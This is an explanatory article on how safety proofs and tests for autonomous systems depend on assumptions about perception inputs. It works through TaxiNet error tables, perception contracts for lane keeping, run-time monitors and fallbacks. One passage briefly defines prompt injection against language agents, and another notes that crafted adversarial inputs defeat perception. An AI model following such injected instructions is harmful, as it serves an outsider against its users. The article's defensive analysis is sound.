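# How safety guarantees for AI agents depend on assumptions about their inputs

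## What a safety guarantee assumes about an agent's inputs

A safety guarantee for an AI agent is a falsifiable claim, based on a proof or tests, about how the agent will behave. The agent may be a car, a drone, or a language model that reads email and runs other programs. It acts on its inputs, so the guarantee holds only if those inputs match the assumptions behind the proof or tests. Nautilus used the example of a car's speedometer in an article on the work of Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph under the limit never speeds. Where the limit is 70, the reading is at most 65, so the true speed is at most 70.

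The arithmetic is correct even if the 5 mph bound is false. If the speedometer is exact and the owner then fits larger tyres that carry the car 10% further with each turn of the wheel, a reading of 65 means a true speed of 71.5 mph, so the driver is speeding despite following the rule. The 5 mph bound is an *input assumption*, a condition on the inputs that must hold for a guarantee to apply to the real agent.

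### The loop from world to action

An agent learns about the world through *perception channels*, such as sensors, tool outputs or retrieved documents. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the loop of a camera-guided vehicle as four equations, which repeat at every time step:

- Sensing, o = g(s, e). The actual state s (the *ground truth*) and the passing conditions e, such as the light, produce an observation o, such as a camera image.
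- Perception, ŝ = h(o). The *perception module* h turns the observation into an estimate ŝ of the state.
- Control policy, u = π(ŝ). The policy picks an action u from the estimate.
- Dynamics, s′ = f(s, u). The action changes the actual state, and the loop begins again.

Whether the vehicle crashes depends on its true state s, but the policy receives only the estimate ŝ. Engineers can usually write down the policy π and the dynamics f. They cannot write down g, because it would have to specify the image a camera produces from every position in every sky condition, and h is typically a neural network too complicated to analyse as a whole. A proof therefore replaces g and h with a simpler assumption, such as a limit on the gap between ŝ and s, so its guarantee covers a model of the loop rather than the loop itself.

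Tests run the real g and h, but only under the conditions that occur during testing. "People carry out tests until they've exhausted their resources and patience," Mitra told the magazine. Testing one component also leaves the rest of the loop untested. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that information can be lost or altered at each boundary between sensor and action, so a high benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system is safe.

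Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of a program concerns how the program relates to a model, and that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. One of his examples was a traffic light that detects waiting vehicles by their metal. Its designers had modelled traffic as cars, and a bicycle does not contain enough iron to trigger it.

### The statement that links proof and world

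Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the missing relation into one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ reads "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies".

| Symbol | Meaning | For the speedometer |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model behind the proof | true speed is within 5 mph of the reading |
| x | material from before deployment, such as training data or calibration logs | the maker's bench tests |
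| w | the real system | this car on its present tyres |
| e | the conditions it meets in use | today's road and weather |
| u | all four together: (w, e, m, x) | the car, the day, the model and the bench tests |
| Ĝ | the abstract guarantee, a property of the model | a reading of 65 or less means a speed of 70 or less |
| A | the assumption that ties model to world | this speedometer, on this car, stays within 5 mph |
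| G | the operational guarantee, a property of the real system | this car, if the driver keeps to the rule, stays at or under 70 |

A proof shows that an agent is safe if an assumption A holds, but someone else has to check that A holds. Li and colleagues require A to be both satisfiable and falsifiable, which rules out vague assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably". If A is false, the proof guarantees nothing. For example, a car whose large tyres make its speedometer read low may still stay under the speed limit, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

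### Four forms of input assumption

Four forms recur, in robots and in software agents:

- Inputs follow a fixed distribution. Example: the pedestrians a delivery robot meets move as the ones in its calibration recordings did.
- Error never exceeds a bound. Example: a drone's estimate of its position stays within 10 cm of the ground truth.
- At most k channels are corrupted. Example: an attacker controls no more than two of a ship's five position sensors.
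- Every item is correctly labelled by who could have written it. Example: an email assistant marks each message from outside as *untrusted data*, meaning data that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered.

These tolerate quite different things. A fixed distribution allows huge errors provided they stay as rare as they were in the data, and so the guarantee comes out as a probability. Its failure is *distribution shift*, a change in how often different inputs occur between testing and use. A bound on error allows the module to be slightly wrong all the time. (The bound that a controller can tolerate is the core of what Mitra's group calls a perception contract.)

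The counting assumption limits how many channels can have an error, but not how large the errors can be. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, assume an upper limit on the number of sensors under attack and search for a subset reliable enough to estimate the state from. Methods that return a single estimate generally need that number to be below half. For example, if three of the ship's five sensors report the same false position, a majority vote picks it, and the attack can't be detected from the readings. The method in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) needs only one sensor that isn't compromised, but it returns a set of possible states instead of one. The limit can also apply over time. Li and colleagues cite a controller whose safety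 proof requires that at most k measurements go missing in any window of m.

A correct label establishes only how much the agent may let an item influence its actions, not whether the item's content is true. Limiting this influence matters because of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in data to make a language agent follow the outsider's instructions.

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more tags, 637 in all. Assumptions about the mathematical model accounted for 53.8% of these tags, and sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the 496 guarantee tags, yet perception assumptions appeared less often with safety guarantees than with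 guarantees of feasibility or performance. Many of these safety proofs seem to rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is good.

The 8.5% figure is rough. The coding was manual and, according to the survey, the broad "system abstraction" tag may include some assumptions that belonged under sensing. Page limits may also have led engineers to leave out assumptions they knew about. The survey excluded research on security, real-time scheduling and interaction with people. Partly because of this, security accounts for only 1% of its guarantee tags, so the survey is a poor guide to how researchers handle attackers. It also didn't cover language agents that only read and write text.

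### Four ways an assumption fails

Some assumptions are false from the start. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith recounts that the officers who assessed the threat doubted the alarm, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. A proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm if the model used in the proof left out the moon.

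In *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design*, Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni (2026) describe a small drone whose controller was meant to keep it 200 mm from a wall. The localisation system reported 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm, so the controller carried on and the drone drifted into the wall. The researchers found no fault in the implementation, but the design had treated the estimated distance as the true one. They propose allowing for the error by keeping a larger estimated distance, which would be 220 mm for an error of 20 mm.

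Other assumptions hold until the environment changes. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. It steered by camera, using a neural network they had trained on images of clear mornings. The network's estimates were good enough to steer by for the first 20 seconds. Then rain began, the errors jumped at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

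Engineers can partly prepare for this kind of failure, at least when they know where the system will be used. Peper and colleagues collect recordings in the new environment and calculate the probability that their model still covers the system there. This probability measures *conformance*, the agreement between the real perception module's errors and the error model in the proof. They then have a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. If the new environment is unlike the old one, the confidence drops, and engineers can see this before they deploy the system.

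An attacker deliberately makes a guarantee's assumptions false. Error rates from ordinary operation are little help against this, because they measure how often the module fails by chance, while an attacker searches for inputs that make it fail and supplies those. These inputs can look normal. People have altered images in ways that fool a neural network but that a human viewer doesn't notice.

An agent's own actions can also make its inputs differ from the data behind its guarantee. Suppose a car keeps a safety margin around its prediction of each pedestrian's path, and the margin comes from recordings of pedestrians near a slow car. The recordings show that people stray little from the prediction, so the engineers let the car drive faster and closer. But people react differently to a fast car, so the recordings no longer describe them. If the engineers record again and adjust the policy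 again, the behaviour changes again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, and *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls it endogenous distribution shift. The first paper's method changes the policy in steps and widens the margin at each step by the most that pedestrians' behaviour could shift in response. This works if there is a known limit on how sharply people react to a given change in driving. The guarantee still depends on an assumption about pedestrians, but the assumption now covers how they react to the car.

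### Run-time monitors and fallbacks

If an assumption can't be proved in advance, a program called a *run-time monitor* can check for violations while the agent runs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how one such monitor can be built by working backwards from the controller to the weakest condition on the perception network's outputs that still keeps the system safe. The monitor checks the outputs against that condition during operation, because proving that the network always meets it is infeasible. When a guarantee depends on several assumptions, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) combines the outputs of their monitors into a single confidence estimate.

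A monitor does not have the ground truth. If it did, the agent could use that instead of its perception module. Most monitors therefore rely on indirect signs, such as an image unlike the training images, and they sometimes miss a dangerous run or stop a safe one. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that operators learn to ignore the alarm after enough false alarms. Eliminating only one kind of error is trivial, since a monitor that always sounds the alarm misses no dangerous runs.

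Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested both kinds on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the *operational design domain*, the conditions the system is designed for. Another flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation or detail, and a third flagged unusual activity inside the network. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Together, the three monitors caught errors on 9.7% of the images, missed them on 10.5%, and rejected another 31.1% that the network had got right, so about three in four rejections were needless. When the researchers added moderate random noise, the unusual-image monitor rejected every image and so missed no errors. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught errors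 on 6% of images and missed them on 33%. The monitors were deliberately simple and better ones exist, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the rejection rate is still too high for safety-critical use.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how harmful and how common failure is. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated the limit for simulated robot arms whose only response to an alarm was to stop and start the task again. The break-even rate is the odds of failure, times the loss from continued running that an early stop avoids, divided by the loss from a needless restart. When most runs succeed, the odds of failure are small, and even a detector that caught every failure immediately would break even with false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. Failure here meant running out of time, and many more false alarms would be acceptable if it meant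 hitting a pedestrian.

An alarm is also useless if it comes too late for anything to help. In one set of 66 failed runs, the same team found only 14 with a moment from which the robot had a reasonable chance of finishing by carrying on. They found 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery move.

A system's *fallback* is what it does when a monitor reports a failed assumption, such as stopping or handing over to a person. Zheng and colleagues favour switching from the learned controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. But a fallback can itself be dangerous. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its camera fails may come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues have the drone plan, at every step, a route to somewhere it can remain safe without the camera, and avoid any move that would leave it without such a route. In simulation, their drone slowed down before a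 road and crossed only once it could reach a landing place on the far side. A comparison drone that looked for a fallback after its camera had failed crash-landed on the road.

The paper also bounds the chance that the monitor misses a perception failure. It is at most δ + 1/(N + 1) + D, where δ is a risk the engineers choose, N is the number of failures in the calibration data, and D measures how far failures in use differ from those. A guarantee of 1% requires at least 100 recorded failures; with fewer, the monitor may have to raise an alarm every time. D is zero if conditions haven't changed, but otherwise, according to the paper, nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. The monitor's guarantee therefore also depends on a fixed distribution. The fallback assumes that the remaining instruments, such as those for speed and tilt, stay accurate throughout, which is usually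 easier to defend than a claim about how a neural network will interpret a wet runway.

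## An aircraft that taxis by camera: error rates from a test set

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead, and the network uses the picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its nose and the line in degrees. A simple controller steers using these estimates, and the process repeats with a new picture as the plane moves. Several research groups have tried out safety proofs on TaxiNet, which makes it useful for comparing what such proofs assume.

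Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated how likely the system is to break either of two rules that came from their industrial partner:

- The plane never leaves the taxiway, which means that it stays within 8 metres of the centre line.
- The plane never points more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would be hard to manoeuvre from there.

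The network is not very accurate. On a test set of 11,108 images, its average error was about 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. Its outputs always lie within the limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, so they never show that the plane has broken a rule.

### A table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera and the network as a single box that takes in the plane's true state and outputs an estimate. Their proof uses only how often each estimate comes out for each true state, which they find by counting, so they don't need an equation for the camera or the network.

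First they divide position into five classes (centre, two on the left and two on the right) and heading into three (straight, left and right). Then they run the network on the test images, whose true states they know, and count how often it gives each answer. Dividing each count by the total for that true state gives a probability. For heading, the result is:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
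|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

Machine-learning engineers call the table of counts a confusion matrix, and they routinely make one anyway. Its size depends on the number of classes, not on the 24-layer network.

A second table, for position, shows that when the plane is on the centre line, the network classifies it as "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with probability 0.148 and "left" with probability 0.010. Overall, the network classifies position correctly in 62% of images and heading correctly in 70%. It does much better when the plane is heading left than when it is heading right. The researchers think the camera's placement may be the reason.

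### Working out the chance of an error

The tables become part of a *Markov chain*, a set of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. These probabilities depend only on the present state. Each ordinary state combines a position class and a heading class, and there are also error states for a plane that has broken a rule. The controller and the plane's movement follow fixed rules, so all the randomness comes from the two tables.

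One step is easy to work by hand. Suppose the plane is on the centre line but heading right, perhaps because it was left of the line and has just steered back. It should now turn left. The controller will turn it further right in two cases:

- The network reads the position correctly but the heading as left. The probability is 0.842 × 0.107 ≈ 0.090.
- The network reads the position as left of the line and the heading as straight or left. The probability is 0.010 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.005.

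The total is about 0.095. In this model, a right turn by a plane already heading right takes it past 35 degrees, so 0.095 is the chance of breaking the heading rule in this one step. For a plane on the line and heading left, the corresponding chance is only 0.148 × 0.043 ≈ 0.006. (Multiplying the entries treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues do this for simplicity, and note that one table for the pair would be more precise.)

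*Probabilistic model checking* extends this to many steps. A simulation would sample some runs and count the failures, but a model checker calculates the probability over all possible runs. If pₙ(s) is the chance of reaching an error state within n steps from state s, then

pₙ(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × pₙ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value is 1 if s is already an error state, and 0 if it isn't and no steps remain.

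For example, suppose a plane starts on the line and points straight along it. With probability 0.266, a misreading makes the controller turn right, which puts the plane right of the line and heading right. From there, the chance of another right turn is 0.037. The chance of breaking the heading rule in two steps is therefore about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1%. The same mistake on the left adds almost nothing. In the study, a program called PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to do a calculation like this for 30 steps.

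### If the error rates change

The calculation assumes that "the distribution of inputs to the network remains fixed over time" and that the test set is representative, meaning that its images are independent samples from that distribution. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and call relaxing them "a challenging but important task for future research".

Suppose that low sun makes the network read "left" twice as often when the plane is heading right, and "straight" correspondingly less often. The 0.107 becomes 0.214 and the 0.377 becomes 0.270. The chance of the bad turn is then 0.842 × 0.214 + 0.010 × (0.270 + 0.214), or about 0.185, which is nearly double the earlier figure. The published proof doesn't change, because all its information about the camera came from the old images.

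Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish a change in which states the plane visits from a change in the error rates within a state. If a new controller leaves the plane off-centre more often, the network's overall accuracy will change, but each row of the table can still be correct, which is an advantage over a single accuracy figure. When the light changes, however, the rows themselves are wrong.

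There is good evidence that TaxiNet's error rates change with the light. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran a version of it more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, the weather and the starting position. They started the plane up to 8 metres from the line and required it to get within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The plane met this requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, the failures disappeared, so the network's errors caused all of them.

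The network did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results went away. A third problem was an intersection with another runway, which hid the markings.

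Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. Adding images of the crossing raised it to 86%, although performance on the rest of the runway got somewhat worse. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but that TaxiNet is a simple prototype nobody intended to deploy.

A representative test set would need the right mixture of all these conditions, and some of them are hard to find by chance. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) found a starting point from which another version of TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the plane off. When they covered the marking in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the plane stayed on. It also stayed on from the same starting point at night, when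 the marking was too dark to matter. Further along the runway, the network lost the centre line at night and the plane left the runway, though in the morning it stayed on. Random simulations took an average of 145 runs to find the side-marking failure once.

This kind of failure causes another problem for the table, even if the test set is perfectly representative. The states in the Markov chain include the plane's distance from the line but not its position along the runway. A mistake that always happens beside one marking and nowhere else therefore goes into the table as a small chance of error everywhere. The chain also draws each error independently, although a shadow or a marking stays in view for several pictures. If two misreadings in a row would take the plane off the taxiway, and each has a probability of 0.1, the chain gives a probability of 0.01 for the pair. If the same shadow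 causes both, the true probability could be as high as 0.1.

Another approach keeps the perception network in the proof and replaces only the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that did this for aircraft taxiing, using a second neural network to generate runway images for any given position and heading. The proof then covers the perception network's response to each generated image, so it doesn't need a measured error rate. But it must instead assume that the generated images are like the ones the real camera will take. The 2026 paper checks its own image model against real frames held out of training, so this check too covers only the conditions in those frames.

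### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time monitor, which they call a guard. To build it, they found patterns of activity inside the network that, in a separate set of 5,554 images, occurred only when the estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One of these patterns matched 755 images. As the plane taxis, the guard rejects any image that produces one of the selected patterns, and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

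The guard passed 82.1% of the 11,108 images. On those, the network's accuracy was modestly higher, at 65.8% for position, up from 62.4%, and 76.0% for heading, up from 70.0%. The errors that matter most for safety fell proportionally more. The chance that the network reads "left" when the plane is heading right dropped from 0.107 to 0.048, which lowers the chance of the bad turn calculated above from 0.095 to about 0.047. The calculated chance of breaking each of the two rules also fell.

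According to the model, the guard causes little disruption because the system almost never aborts. One image fails with probability 0.179, so the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. However, this calculation again assumes that images fail independently. If a shadow makes the first image fail, nine more images of the same shadow will probably fail as well. The guard's pass rate and the improved accuracy also may not hold in conditions unlike the test set, since the researchers measured both on the same 11,108 images.

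### Intervals instead of single probabilities

None of the 2,101 images of a plane heading left were classified as "right", so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. But a mistake that happens once in a thousand images could easily not appear in 2,101. Each entry in the table is an estimate from a limited number of images, so a range would be safer. The 0.107 comes from 211 of 1,972 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.12. Over that range, the chance of the bad turn is between about 0.08 and 0.11.

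Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their final results, but this was much slower than the original calculation. They couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours, and even for that they had to leave out the transitions that never occurred in their data.

These intervals account for sampling error but not distribution shift. The doubled rate of 0.214 is far outside the range of 0.09 to 0.12. Collecting more images under the old conditions would narrow the range without bringing it closer to 0.214.

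Peper and colleagues therefore use intervals and then check separately whether a new environment fits inside them. Their model is an *interval Markov decision process*. It is like a Markov chain, except that each probability is a range. Also, where the model is too coarse to settle which state comes next, it allows several. The model checker assumes the worst in both respects. The method has three steps, each with its own Greek letter:

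1. Build the model from data in the original environment. α is the accepted chance that the true error rates are not all inside the intervals.
2. Run the model checker. β is the highest chance of breaking the safety rule that any set of rates inside the intervals allows.
3. Collect new data in the environment where the system will work. γ is the probability, given those data, that the error rates there are not all inside the intervals.

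Steps 1 and 2 guarantee, with confidence 1 − α, that the system is safe in the original environment with probability at least 1 − β. Step 3 replaces 1 − α with 1 − γ to give the nested guarantee for the new environment.

To find γ, the researchers first treat all possible error rates in a state as equally likely, then update this distribution with what they observe there. They draw many sets of rates from the updated distribution and count how many fall inside the intervals. If 700 out of 1,000 do, the confidence for that state is 0.7. They repeat this for every state, and γ is the median confidence.

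A smaller α makes the intervals wider, so the error rates in a new environment are more likely to fall inside them. But wider intervals also include worse error rates, so the model checker can prove less about safety.

Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target in a square 12 units wide. The agent knows its own position exactly and, instead of camera images, gets a noisy estimate of the target's position. In four new datasets from the original environment, the confidence that the model still fitted was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then added a constant bias to the estimates, and the confidence was 0 in each of ten biased environments.

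This is a clean separation, but the test was easy. The agent succeeds if it gets within 2 units of the target, and even the smallest of the ten biases was 2.45 units. Its success rate fell from 100% to 50.5% with the smallest bias and to 2.5% with the largest. The guarantee for the original environment was a success rate of at least 58%, so it was false in all ten shifted environments. The researchers left out biases between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't say conclusively whether those environments should count as shifted. The guarantee may still have been true for the smaller biases, so it's unclear what the right answer would have been. An engineer moving a system to a slightly different airport would face the same uncertainty.

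The median is also a weak summary. The square has 576 tiles, each of which is a state, and the median could be high even if the confidence were zero in 287 of them. The median is no use if the agent spends its time in those tiles. Peper and colleagues chose it because some tiles have very little data, which makes the minimum unstable and often far too low. But their theorem requires the error rates in every state to fall within their intervals, and a median of 0.7 doesn't show that they do. If each tile had an independent 75% chance of meeting this requirement, the chance that they all did would be about 10⁻⁷². That figure overstates the danger, since one tile slightly outside its interval would hardly affect safety. Still, the reported 0.65 to 0.78 is better read as a score for how similar two environments are than as the theorem's 1 − γ.

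The published algorithm has a similar problem with α. It divides α among the possible estimates within each state but not among the states, so the chance that some interval in the model is wrong can be well above α. Scarbro and Mangal divide α over every combination of state and estimate, which gives wider intervals but covers the whole table.

The proven safety figure also depends heavily on the size of the tiles. In one comparison using the same agent, the model checker could guarantee a success rate of only 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, but 99.98% with tiles half as wide.

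The second test system does use images. It is a standard simulation in which a car has to build up speed between two hills to reach the top of one. The model checker guaranteed success with probability 0.9991 from easy starting points, such as one where the car is already near the top and moving towards it at full speed. Peper and colleagues say the most obvious limitation of their method is scale. It also needs separate data for every tile, and they suggest that a single model covering all the states would need less data.

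Scarbro and Mangal use intervals while the system is running, and TaxiNet is one of their test cases. Their program, called a shield, tracks the probability of each true state, given all the estimates so far. Because the error rates are ranges, these probabilities are ranges too. Suppose a plane is in state 1 or state 2, with a 40% to 60% chance of state 1. The network then gives a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the chance of state 1 is now between 54% and 87%. If a turn is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower figure, 54%, and blocks the turn if the engineers have required at least a 60% chance of safety.

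The shield can therefore compensate for a single bad reading, which the original controller can't do because it acts only on the latest reading. But the method that comes with a guarantee was too slow for the largest of the four test cases, and the guarantee holds only if the true error rates are inside the intervals.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the plane safe

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by four of the researchers behind the original error tables, works out what the perception module must do to keep the plane safe, without assuming how often the network is wrong. It first confirms that the controller works when perception is perfect. It then allows every possible estimate at every step and uses a program to work backwards from the error states, removing each estimate that could lead to one. The remaining estimates define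 the *weakest assumption*, and the plane is safe exactly when its perception module satisfies it. A stronger assumption would also guarantee safety, but it would rule out some safe modules.

The monitor uses only the network's outputs, which have three classes for position and three for heading, and it has only seven states. The plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight. If the network reports that the plane is left of the line and heading right, both parts of the estimate are wrong, but the controller still steers straight ahead, as it would with the correct estimate. The network can repeat this mistake forever and the plane will stay on the line. But if a wrong estimate makes the plane turn right, the next estimate has to make it turn left. Any other estimate violates the assumption, and the monitor aborts.

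This guarantee holds in any light and any weather because it doesn't depend on the images, whereas a worst-case bound on the network's error would have to hold for each image. The monitor works out the plane's position from the commands the plane has received, so the remaining assumptions are that the plane starts where the model puts it and responds to each command as the model predicts. A slippery taxiway could make the second assumption false.

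The other drawback is that the monitor aborts often. The researchers combined it with error rates from the 11,108 images and found that the chance of an abort approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. Multiplying out their published rates gives about an 8% chance of an abort by the second image.

The assumption is probably more useful for deciding what to ask of the network in the first place. A second version, which includes the plane's true state as well as the estimates, gives a rule for single images. For example, if the plane is more than 2.7 metres right of the line and heading more than about 12 degrees to the right, there are three acceptable answers:

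- near the line and heading right
- right of the line and heading straight
- right of the line and heading right

Only the last is correct, but all three make the controller turn left. An ordinary accuracy test would count the first two as errors. Engineers can use rules like this to test or train a network on the mistakes that matter. The project's industrial partner was using them to help set its requirements for the network.

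## A car that keeps its lane by camera: errors the controller can tolerate

The TaxiNet rule for single images resembles what Mitra's group calls a *perception contract*, which gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state of a vehicle. An estimate in the set is acceptable even if it is wrong. According to *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the weakest assumption in the TaxiNet work depends only on the controller and the plane's movement, whereas engineers also fit a perception contract to the errors of a particular perception module. The group began with a car that keeps its lane by camera.

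### Invariant sets

A proof about a single step can cover a whole drive if it uses an *invariant set* of states. If the car is in this set now, it will still be in the set at the next step, and therefore at every later step. If every state in the set is safe, a car that starts in the set stays safe for the whole drive.

Not every set of safe states is invariant. A car that is inside its lane but pointing sharply at the edge is safe now but will cross the line a moment later, so an invariant set for a real car has to limit its heading as well as its position. Engineers usually first prove that the controller keeps the car in the set when perception is perfect, then work out how much perception error they can allow.

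A simplified car without a heading shows how this works. Let x be its distance from the lane centre in metres, with positive numbers to the right. At each step, x changes to

x′ = x − 0.3y + d

where y is the camera's estimate of x, and d is a push from the wind or the slope of the road, of at most 0.15 m either way. The car must stay within 0.9 m of the centre.

If perception is perfect, y = x, so x′ = 0.7x + d. From the right edge, the next offset is at most 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78 m. The range from −0.9 to 0.9 is therefore invariant.

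If the estimate is wrong by e, then y = x + e and x′ = 0.7x − 0.3e + d. To keep the car in the lane under the worst push, 0.7x − 0.3e must be between −0.75 and 0.75. At the right edge, 0.7x is 0.63, which leaves 0.12, so the estimate can be up to 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4 m too low. If it is 0.6 m too low, the car steers too weakly and can end up at 0.9 − 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.96 m. At the centre, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 m in either direction.

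| True offset x | Permitted estimates y | Error tolerable in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −2.5 to 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 0.3 m | −1.5 to 3.5 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.6 m | −0.5 to 4.5 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.9 m | 0.5 to 5.5 m | 0.4 m |

A single limit for the whole lane would have to be 0.4 m. A camera that is sometimes wrong by 1 m near the centre, but never by more than 0.3 m near the edges, would break that limit but still keep the car in its lane, so the contract should depend on the state. The permitted error also depends on its direction. At the right edge, the estimate can be 4.6 m too high, because that only makes the car steer harder towards the centre.

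The contract also depends on which invariant set the engineers choose. With perfect perception, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 m is invariant too, since 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. But a proof that used this narrower range would allow no underestimate at its edges, a requirement no real camera could meet.

### Conformance and correctness

If M(x) is the set of permitted estimates in state x, the contract has to meet two conditions:

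- **Conformance:** in every state in the invariant set, and in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the real module's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** from every state in the invariant set, any estimate in M(x) makes the controller move the car to a state that is also in the set.

If the contract is correct and the module conforms to it, the car never leaves the invariant set. Enlarging M(x) makes it easier for a module to conform but harder for the contract to be correct. If M(x) contained every possible estimate, any module would conform, but the contract would not keep the car in its lane. If M(x) contained only the exact true value, the contract would be correct, but no module would conform.

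Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the equations for the car's movement. But they can only test conformance, because nobody has a formal description of which images go with which true states, as *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) explains.

### Learning a contract from images

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built an early form of contract for a simulated electric car. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and further software turns them into an offset from the lane centre and a heading. The researchers divided the possible offsets and headings into a grid of between 40 and 160 cells. For each cell, they found the permitted estimates in two steps:

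1. They ran the perception software on images with known true states and fitted a line to its estimates. This line includes any usual bias, and it gives the centre of the permitted set.
2. A solver found the estimate nearest to that centre that would make the controller break the invariant. The permitted set is a circle with a radius just below that distance.

They then used a program-checking tool to confirm that the controller's actual code preserves the invariant for any estimate in the circles.

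This construction guarantees correctness, so the remaining step is to count how many real estimates fall inside the circles. In several cells of the finest grid, more than 90% of the estimates did. Each cell had at least 300 test images, so, with 90% confidence, the true share in a cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this share as the probability that the car is safe, because distribution shift could change it.

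The contract did worst at the centre of the lane. The invariant required a combined measure of offset and heading error never to increase, and a car exactly on the centre line can only get worse. Requiring the measure to stay below a fixed limit instead removed the problem at the centre. The contract still failed where the car was far to one side and pointing further out, which really is unsafe. The original invariant gave the same pattern for a robot driving between rows of crops, with images from three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco.

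Circles fit lopsided errors poorly, so Astorga and colleagues used decision trees, which can describe irregular sets. A learning program builds a tree that permits all the safe estimates in the training data. A solver then searches for an estimate that the tree permits but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learning program adds it to the data as a counterexample and builds a new tree. The researchers used 24,144 images for the car and 7,733 for the crop robot.

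The trees permitted almost all of the safe estimates in the training data. The circles permitted about 95% of them in cells where every training image was safe, but only 51% in the other cells. The trees took more than 90 seconds per cell, and the circles about 5. One tree applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing back towards it. All of its conditions limit errors that would make the car steer back too weakly, as in the simplified example.

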